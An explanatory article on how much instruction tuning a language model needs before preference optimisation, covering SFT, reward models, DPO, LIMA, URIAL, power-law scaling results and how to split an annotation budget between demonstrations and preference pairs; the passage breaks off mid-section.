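# How much instruction tuning does a language model need before preference optimisation?

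## What are the two stages, and why are they run in this order?

A large language model starts out as a base model, a network pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on demonstrations, each a prompt paired with an example answer. When the prompts are instructions, SFT is also called instruction tuning. The second stage, preference optimisation, trains the model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Somebody, often an expert, has to write the example answers for SFT, so it matters how many that stage needs.

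### What a base model does with a request

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of the base model GPT-3 trained in both stages. OpenAI asked each model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity and the big bang. InstructGPT's answer began by explaining that people went to the moon. GPT-3's reply is a reasonable guess at how a document would continue, since the prompt could easily be one item in a list of similar requests.

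*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper behind InstructGPT, gives more examples. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts. When asked a question about a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and noted that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. So the base model can often do the task, but it doesn't reliably do it when asked. OpenAI similarly described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

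Larger base models behave similarly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (everything that happens to a model after pretraining), Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain, followed by fragments of an encyclopedia entry about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, also named Bush, but it gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Base models are becoming more flexible, according to the slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, because developers now use better data mixtures and add a "midtraining" phase before post-training. A base model of 2026 may therefore need less instruction tuning than GPT-3 did.

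### One article through both stages

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper, shows how a model responds to the same prompt at each stage. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, then sampled summaries from several versions of the same 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model.

The base model wrote one sentence about bad weather grounding the plane in China for two weeks. After SFT on human-written summaries, the model wrote three short sentences in the style of a news digest, covering the weather, the date the plane left Abu Dhabi and the point about renewable energy. Preference training after SFT kept that form but changed the content. The summary now gave the delay as two and a half weeks, described the attempt to circle the world without fuel, and mentioned the pilots and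 the route so far.

This fits Lambert's general account, in which SFT teaches format and basic instruction following, while preference optimisation improves style and qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify, with a smaller gain in capability. The stages overlap, since both adjust the same weights, and preference optimisation could in principle teach some of what SFT does.

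### The training objectives

SFT minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its example answer and $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the set of demonstrations. The model with adjustable weights $\theta$ is $\pi_\theta$, the probability it gives to the whole answer is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training raises the probability of each token of the demonstration given the tokens before it. The loss contains no bad answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that it also does not distinguish errors that matter, such as an invented fact, from those that don't, such as an unlucky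 choice of synonym.

Preference data supplies the missing contrast. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The classic method first trains a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with weights $\phi$ that gives any answer a single number:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

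The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in reward into a probability, following the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If two answers have equal rewards, a judge is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer's reward is higher by 2, the judge has about an 88% chance of preferring it. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference.

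The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. For answers sampled from the trained model, it averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer is under the trained model than under the reference model. Beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model was trained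 on.

The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form, which is worth having in hand because it explains a lot about the first stage:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. In this formula, preference optimisation reweights the answers the reference model would already write. If a good and a poor answer differ in reward by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponential multiplies the odds of the good answer by $e^5$, about 148. If the reference model writes the good answer once for every ten poor ones, then the optimum, counting just these two answers, picks the good one 94% of the time. If the reference ratio is one to ten thousand, the optimum picks it less than 2% of the time. A lower $\beta$ would raise that share, but it would also let the model move towards answers where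 the reward model is unreliable.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula above to express the reward in terms of the policy, that is, the language model under training:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute. It is the same for both answers to a prompt, however, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and inserting the result into the reward-model loss gives

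$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w-h_l)\big)\Big],\qquad h_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

The average runs over the preference pairs. The term $h_w$ compares the preferred answer's current log-probability with its log-probability under the reference model, and $h_l$ does the same for the rejected answer. At the start the two models are identical, so both terms are zero. Each update pushes the model towards $y_w$ and away from $y_l$, and pushes harder on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Only the gap between $h_w$ and $h_l$ enters the loss, so the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls by more.

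### Stored answers or fresh ones

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. The model doesn't generate text during training, so the method is stable and takes little compute, but the pairs may come from a different model whose answers are very unlike those of the model being trained.

Online reinforcement learning (online RL) trains the model on answers it writes during training. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and another network, the critic, estimates the expected score. PPO makes an answer more likely if it beats the estimate and less likely if it falls short, and limits how much one update can change the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and rates each one against the rest of the group. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*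 (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training, reports that recent work favours critic-free methods. The score can come from a reward model or from a verifiable reward, which is a rule or program that checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Online RL can reinforce only the answers the model samples, and DPO penalises the model for moving away from its reference, so both depend on the starting model. If that model rarely produces the wanted kind of answer, the results are weak, which is known as the cold-start problem.

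### How the order arose

Early preference training did not always follow SFT. In their summarisation runs, Ziegler and colleagues penalised departures from the pretrained model itself and tried preference training both with and without SFT beforehand. Their labellers preferred the version without SFT by 80% to 20% on Reddit posts and 74% to 26% on news articles.

The version without SFT had mostly learned to copy, so that result isn't a strong case for skipping the first stage. On Reddit posts, it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time, compared with 6% for the version that started from SFT. The labellers liked copying so much that they also preferred a post's first three sentences to a human-written summary 97% of the time. SFT followed by preference training scored higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries. Copying did make the summaries more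 accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 11 from the model trained with both stages. The experiment shows that the starting point can change which behaviour preference training amplifies.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues treated SFT as the standard first step. They filtered a Reddit dataset to 123,169 posts with summaries, held out about 5% for validation and fine-tuned on the rest. They then collected 64,832 human comparisons, trained a reward model and ran PPO. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

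Ouyang and colleagues extended the recipe from summaries to general requests with InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for SFT, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for PPO. Demonstrations made up a little over a quarter of the human data if each labelled prompt counts once. But labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each comparison prompt, and a ranking of four gives six pairs, so demonstrations made up about 6% or less if each pair counts separately. A ratio between the two stages is therefore ambiguous unless its unit is stated.

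In 2023, DPO replaced the reward model and the PPO run but kept SFT as the first stage. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for one of their datasets, a collection of 170,000 dialogues with preference labels. They made one by fine-tuning a base model on the preferred answers alone, then ran DPO on that model. The preferred answer in any preference pair can serve as a demonstration, so a developer with no separate instruction data can still run SFT first.

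Lambert now lists RL with verifiable rewards as another type of post-training, alongside SFT and preference optimisation. Jiang and colleagues find that developers still usually apply SFT and RL in sequence, although a growing number of methods mix them.

### The reasons for putting SFT first

Some of the reasons for this order concern data collection. Labellers need answers worth comparing, and comparing two continuations that both ignore the question gives little information about how to answer it. Stiennon and colleagues drew their initial summaries for comparison from the SFT model, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons also came from supervised models. Collecting the prompts depended on supervised tuning too. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues first had labellers write some, trained early models on demonstrations, and then gathered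 the instructions that people typed into those models.

Instruction tuning also comes first because preference optimisation builds on the SFT model, which provides the initial weights for the policy and the reward model and serves as the reference for the KL penalty. If the reference were a base model, the penalty would pull the policy back towards rambling and continuing lists. A chat model also has to recognise where the user's turn ends and its own begins, and RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* notes that every later stage relies on this formatting. More generally, Lambert argues that preference training "requires a strong starting point" because a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and hard optimisation against a proxy goes wrong.

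These are good reasons for having a first stage, but they give little indication of how large it should be. A model would meet nearly all of these needs if it answered when asked, in the right format, and its answers varied somewhat in quality. GPT-3 answered that code question half the time without any fine-tuning.

### Four ways to separate the stages

Proposals to loosen the link between SFT and preference optimisation differ a good deal in what they ask for:

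- Skipping SFT means starting preference optimisation or online RL from the base model, with no demonstrations.
- Shrinking SFT keeps it in first place but cuts the number of demonstrations, perhaps to a few hundred or a few thousand.
- Tuning each stage without regard to the other means choosing the instruction data and the length of training by how good the SFT model looks on its own, on the assumption that the best SFT model is also the best starting point.
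- Training the two in parallel means running both from the same base model at the same time and combining the results afterwards. Putting both losses into a single run, as some of the methods in Jiang and colleagues' survey do, ties the stages closer together instead.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Even if a thousand demonstrations work as well as a hundred thousand, zero may not be enough. The InstructGPT work also gives some reason to doubt that developers can judge SFT by its loss on held-out examples. That loss began to worsen after one pass over the demonstrations, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. They chose the final SFT model by its reward score.

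The main question here is how few demonstrations are enough to keep most of the final quality. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) frame this as an allocation problem in *Balancing the Budget*. A developer can afford a fixed amount of annotated data and must decide what fraction should be demonstrations, with the rest being preference pairs. That fraction is the SFT share. What matters is the model's quality after both stages, so a smaller share can be the better choice even if it leaves the SFT model visibly worse, as long as the extra preference pairs more than make up the difference.

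## How many demonstrations does a base model need to follow instructions?

About a thousand well-chosen demonstrations can make a strong base model answer questions like an assistant. Accuracy in mathematics and multi-step reasoning keeps rising well past that number, though each gain takes more data than the last. The experiments below stop after SFT or involve no training, but several compare their models with finished products that also had preference training.

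### LIMA's thousand examples

The best-known evidence for a small instruction-tuning stage comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which also named the idea behind it, the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means turning a base model into an assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

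The team collected exactly 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400 of them, wikiHow articles 200, and a Reddit forum for creative writing 150. Another 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the last 200 themselves. They wanted varied questions with answers in a uniform style, so from Stack Exchange they kept only top answers that scored at least 10, ran between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and were not written in the first person.

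They then fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on this set. As with InstructGPT, the loss on held-out text rose while the answers improved, so they picked the final checkpoint by hand, using 50 development prompts.

For the main test, each model wrote one answer to each of 300 new prompts, and crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, Claude's on 46%, Bard's on 58% and DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, on 65%. These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4's answer on the other 57% of prompts.

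LIMA also beat Alpaca 65B, which is the more informative comparison because both models started from the same base. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 demonstrations, written mostly by another language model. The result shows that 1,000 carefully prepared demonstrations can beat 52,000 less carefully prepared ones, but not how well a model would do with 52,000 careful ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested quantity separately by training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on increasingly large samples of the filtered Stack Exchange data. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and a 16-fold increase in data did not improve their scores. Filtering for quality raised the score by half a point when the number of examples was fixed at 2,000. The plateau was found only for more data of the same kind, from one source, under one measure of helpfulness.

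Adding a few examples of a missing kind could still improve the model a lot. None of the 1,000 demonstrations was a conversation of several turns, and LIMA lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in six out of ten test chats. After the team added 30 dialogues, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. With only 13 demonstrations of how to handle a harmful request, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. The team also acknowledged that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer.

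### What tuning changes, token by token

LIMA's evidence for the hypothesis is indirect, because a good result from little data doesn't show what the data changed. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a base model directly with its tuned version. They generated an answer with Llama-2-7B-chat, always taking the most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

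Over 1,000 prompts, the chat model's token was the base model's most likely token 77.7% of the time and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the openings of apologies and lists. In one answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size came at positions where the two models agreed. The gap between the models also shrank as the answer went on.

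This is good evidence that the base model can continue a good answer, but weaker evidence that it would produce one, because at each step it is given the chat model's preceding words. In an answer of 200 tokens, 7.8% is about 16 places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token. These places cluster near the beginning, where a model either starts to answer or starts to do something different. The count also treats all tokens alike, even though one wrong digit spoils a calculation however many of the surrounding words match.

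### Three examples in the prompt

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt might be able to do the same. Lin and colleagues tried this with URIAL, a method that leaves the base model's weights unchanged. It puts the same 1,011 tokens of text before every question, with a description of a helpful assistant and three example exchanges. The team wrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with an engaging opening, numbered points where they fit, and a short summary.

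OpenAI models graded responses to the team's own set of 1,000 prompts on six qualities, each from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the official version tuned with SFT. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, while its official chat version, which had both SFT and preference training, scored 4.67. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, below its chat version's 4.47 but well above the 2.90 it scored with a bare template. Lin and colleagues expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agents would still need training.

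URIAL looks less impressive on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*

| Base model | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

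Much of the gap comes from the second turn. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 7.71 on first turns but 5.09 on second turns, where the tuned version scored 8.51. Part of the reason is that URIAL's examples were all single exchanges. Extending them to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44.

The official models had much more training than a small SFT stage, so we can learn little from the table about SFT by itself. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison, using the same examples (from 3 up to 4,000) either in the prompt or for fine-tuning. With high-quality data, the two methods had almost identical first-turn scores. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn, where the prompted models did worse than the base model with no examples, which suggests they copied the single-turn pattern too closely.

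Two of their other experiments bear on how little a base model needs. In one, Mistral-7B-v0.2 was given no examples, but the software always took the most likely token and discouraged repetition. The model scored 6.61 on first turns, close to its 7.00 with URIAL. In the other, the researchers removed the questions from URIAL's prompt and kept only the answers. The same model scored 6.94, so nearly all of the benefit came from seeing what an answer looks like. Pairing each question with the wrong answer lowered the score to 5.04.

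### Power-law gains on tasks with right answers

Everything so far rests on graders' opinions of whole answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured performance on standard benchmarks instead, and found no plateau. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on one task at a time, with 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations for as long as the data lasted. The training sets were:

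- 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K
- 2,700 "multi-hop" questions, where the answer to one question is needed to answer the next
- 10,000 coding problems
- 5,000 demanding instructions from a dataset called Conifer, and 15,000 plainer ones from Dolly, both tested on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check

A power law fitted the scores:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

$P$ is the score in per cent, $D$ is the number of demonstrations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model and task. Doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$, whatever the starting point, so a large $b$ means slow progress. Putting the published constants for Llama-3-8B into the formula gives these values:

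| Task | $b$ | Score at 1,000 | Score at 2,000 | Relative gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.66 | 48.0 | 52.5 | 9.5% |
| Multi-hop questions | 7.77 | 28.1 | 30.7 | 9.3% |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 11.90 | 55.5 | 58.8 | 6.0% |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 21.12 | 42.9 | 44.3 | 3.3% |
| Coding | 23.43 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 3.0% |

In mathematics, going from 1,000 to 2,000 demonstrations adds about 4.5 points. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 adds 5 points, so each new demonstration contributes roughly half as much. Doubling the score would take about 200 times the data. For coding, a thousand extra demonstrations add about one point, which a developer might reasonably call a plateau.

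Results from the two instruction datasets support LIMA's claim about the importance of data quality. According to the fitted curves, all 15,000 Dolly examples would bring the model to about 49%, less than it reaches with 1,000 Conifer examples. Conifer's prompts resemble the test more closely, so some of its advantage comes from relevance rather than quality.

The formula summarises only a few points and shouldn't be extrapolated far. It would reach 100% in mathematics at around 280,000 demonstrations, so the curve must flatten before then. It also fits some of the data within its range poorly. For multi-hop questions it gives 28% at 1,000 demonstrations, but Raghavendra and colleagues report 36% elsewhere in the same paper for a model trained on that many, on a test of only 100 questions. With so few points per curve, a logarithm might fit about as well. The upward trend in mathematics is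 more certain than its exact shape, since the team saw a similar trend on GSM1k, a private set of new problems meant to detect models that had seen the public test.

A better base model shifts the curve up more than it changes the slope. The fit for Llama-3-70B gives 69% in mathematics at 1,000 demonstrations and 74% at 2,000. Llama-3-8B gains about as many points from the same doubling, but even with all 7,500 demonstrations it scores lower than Llama-3-70B does with 1,000.

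### What saturates early

To find out what the extra data improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. They compared the base model with versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. The training answers followed a fixed format of sub-questions, a delimiter and the final result. Formatting mistakes had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling up to the full set.

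A hundred demonstrations is the closest estimate in this work of how many a model needs to learn format alone, but that figure is for one rigid format on one task. An assistant has to handle many kinds of request, and LIMA's 30 dialogues show that the model can need a handful of examples for each new kind. The model also had to learn from LIMA's demonstrations when to stop, because training put a new end-of-turn marker after every message.

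An earlier paper, *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), found a similar split across broader skills. It trained LLaMA models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on different fractions of three datasets, covering general conversation, mathematics and coding. Conversational ability, measured by MT-Bench, appeared with about 1,000 examples and improved slowly after that. Mathematics kept improving with more data at every model size. Coding was erratic in the smaller models and improved steadily only in the largest. When the datasets were mixed, training on one skill improved the others if data was scarce but interfered with them if it was plentiful. The number of demonstrations needed for several skills is therefore not simply the sum of the numbers needed for each.

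Zhou and colleagues also hypothesised that a model's knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. After fine-tuning on the events, the base model answered 37% of the questions that required combining an event with another fact. A version first trained on multi-hop reasoning, in training that added no new facts, answered 55%. So SFT can add facts, and earlier SFT can make them more usable. This conflicts with a strict reading of the hypothesis, in which all knowledge comes from pretraining, but fits "almost entirely" better, because 100 facts are very few compared with what pretraining supplies.

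### How the judge changes the verdict

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each, one from the LIMA data and one from GSM8K. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA version's answers 84% of the time.

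On the multi-hop questions, the judge favoured the more accurate model. It preferred the specialist's answers 57% of the time and the LIMA version's 20%, and their accuracies were 36% and 21%. Automatic judges therefore don't always reward a chatty style. In LIMA's own study, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, not far below the 82% at which crowd workers agreed with one another. The problem comes from comparing answers by preference when one of them is correct.

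Much of the disagreement over how many demonstrations are enough comes from how the models are evaluated. A request for parenting advice has many good answers, and once a model gives one fluently, a grader sees little difference between it and a model trained on ten times the data. Scores on a mathematics benchmark keep rising for as long as the model improves. Neither measure is wrong, but a developer who wants a model that can calculate shouldn't use a preference test to decide how many demonstrations to train it on.

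### The hypothesis since 2025

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) complicated the split between style and reasoning. It fine-tuned a model on 817 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. The model scored 57.1% on AIME, a hard American school competition, and 94.8% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Earlier SFT models in the comparison had used about a hundred times as much data and scored 6.5% and 59.2%. Ye and colleagues concluded that difficult reasoning also needs few demonstrations, provided that pretraining covered the subject well and the examples show the model how to work through problems at length.

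LIMO's 817 examples don't show how many a base model needs, because training started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning. The count also doesn't reflect the work of selecting the examples. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used strong reasoning models to discard those that were too easy. Still, LIMO weakens any rule that reasoning always takes tens of thousands of demonstrations. The power-law constants are specific to particular models and data, and a richer base model with longer solutions can start much higher.

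In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They counted as superficial whatever a base model can gain from retraining only its final layer, the linear step that turns internal activations into token probabilities. Retraining that layer was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but it left a clear gap to the fully tuned model on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

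Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that these disputes persist because nobody had defined the hypothesis precisely. They replace "knowledge" and "format" with the length of a computer program:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

One version of the superficial alignment hypothesis concerns the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$ given access to a model's weights $\theta$. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of weight changes. This version claims that many useful tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

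Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the team searched for short programs that work. Olmo3-32B, taken from the end of its first pretraining stage, scored 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) and 78.4% with one of 151 kilobytes. The GSM8K score of the smaller SmolLM3 levelled off only at around 6.2 gigabytes. After full post-training, scores hardly depended on program length beyond about 10,000 bits. The developers' post-training data included training examples for the same benchmarks, which may explain part of this result.

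Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept the power law found by Raghavendra and colleagues but deny that it refutes the hypothesis. Under the definition, a short program can be enough to do a task fairly well even if doing it as well as possible takes a much longer one. They are more critical of Chen and colleagues. They find that retraining the final layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to restrict superficial changes to that layer.

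This seems like the most defensible form of the hypothesis, but it lacks some of what made LIMA interesting to somebody with an annotation budget. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set thresholds for program length or score, so no single result could refute the hypothesis. Their measure also ignores how hard the program is to find. A compact set of weight changes may need a large dataset to train, so its length doesn't show how many demonstrations somebody had to write.

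The number of demonstrations a developer needs therefore depends on the score they want. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra and colleagues found that with fewer than about 1,000 annotated examples in total, it was best to make them all demonstrations. Beyond that, the developer has to weigh the next doubling of SFT data against the preference pairs the same money would buy.

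## How should a fixed data budget be split between demonstrations and preferences?

With more than about 1,000 annotated examples, mixing demonstrations and preference pairs usually works better than using demonstrations alone, and the pairs can make up most of the data. The exact split is often not critical, because many splits give a final score within 10% of the best.

### The budget sweep

The case for spending most of a large budget on preference pairs comes from *Balancing the Budget*, for which Raghavendra and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2025 has the same headline findings as the February preprint.

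They started from two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and repeated the sweep on smaller models from both families, down to 1 billion parameters. Each run had a budget of between 100 and 20,000 examples and an SFT share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. A demonstration and a preference pair each counted as one example, so a budget of 10,000 with a 25% share meant 2,500 demonstrations followed by 7,500 pairs. Each run made two passes over the demonstrations in SFT, then two over the pairs in DPO.

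The team ran the experiment separately on four tasks:

- Summarisation used Reddit posts with human-written summaries and human comparisons. GPT-4o judged whether the model's summary was better than the reference.
- Helpfulness used rated answers from the HelpSteer datasets. The best answer to a prompt served as a demonstration, and the best and worst together formed a pair. GPT-4o again compared the results with reference answers.
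- Instruction following used machine-generated data from Tülu 3, and IFEval as the test.
- Grade-school mathematics used GPT-4o's solutions to GSM8K problems as demonstrations, and accuracy on the GSM8K test set as the score.

Within each task, both kinds of data came from people or both came from machines, so a difference in quality between human and machine data couldn't determine the result. No prompt appeared in both stages, because reusing prompts had made results worse in early experiments.

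All the runs used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This made so many runs practical, but the best split might be different if every weight were updated, because that can change a model more.

### What a better split is worth

Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT alone beat every mixture below 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, runs with a larger share of preference pairs did better, and they suggest about three pairs for every demonstration as a cost-effective ratio. Leaving out SFT gave worse results than a mixture, especially in mathematics. The pattern was similar when they replaced DPO with KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad. They also varied the relative price of the two kinds of data, and at most prices, buying mainly preference data after some initial SFT was still the better use of the budget.

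The data budget at which mixtures overtake SFT is less certain. In its conclusion, the paper recommends SFT alone below 1,000 examples and a mixture above 10,000. Between those sizes, the better choice may depend on the task.

On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75% share. It helps to turn these percentages into counts:

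| Total budget | SFT share | Demonstrations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25% | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 20,000 | 75% | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The larger budget had only 1,250 more pairs but 13,750 more demonstrations, and the extra data barely improved performance. This is mostly evidence that demonstrations add little after the first thousand or so, at least when a few thousand pairs follow. It doesn't show that 5,000 examples can match 20,000 that are split well.

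The comparison probably slightly understates the value of demonstrations in mathematics. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so 15,000 demonstrations must include several solutions to many problems, which should teach less than solutions to new problems would. Raghavendra and colleagues note that in mathematics even the best mixture improved only modestly on SFT alone. A developer who wants a mathematics model and cannot collect preferences may therefore lose little by using SFT alone.

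The mathematics budget also leaves out 1,000 demonstrations used to create the preference data. The team tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model on these demonstrations, then sampled from it to produce answers for the preference pairs. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for format and correctness. A developer starting from nothing would need the demonstrations before collecting any pairs. Runs with at least 1,000 demonstrations of their own could have reused the same ones, so the omission mainly makes runs with fewer look better than they should, including those with a nominal SFT share of zero.

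### A region instead of a single best share

Knowing the best share is less useful if its neighbours are nearly as good. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, therefore looked for every share that comes close to the best. They call this set the near-optimal region:

$$R_\varepsilon=\{\,r:\ S(r)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,S_{\max}\,\}$$

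Here $r$ is an SFT share, $S(r)$ is the final score it gives for a particular model and budget, and $S_{\max}$ is the best score at any share tested. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the best score that the developer is willing to lose. The width of the region is its largest share minus its smallest.

The following scores are invented to illustrate the definition. They are percentages of correct answers, and both models have the same budget.

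| SFT share | Small model (invented) | Large model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 50 |
| 25% | 40 | 76 |
| 50% | 39 | 80 |
| 75% | 37 | 77 |
| 100% | 33 | 73 |

The small model's best score is 40, so a 10% tolerance includes every share that scores at least 36. Its region runs from 25% to 75%, a width of 50 points. The large model's best score is 80, so its threshold is 72 and its region runs from 25% to 100%, a width of 75 points. At a 5% tolerance, the thresholds rise to 38 and 76, and the widths shrink to 25 and 50 points.

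Wang and colleagues also measured how well a region found on a small model carries over to a large one:

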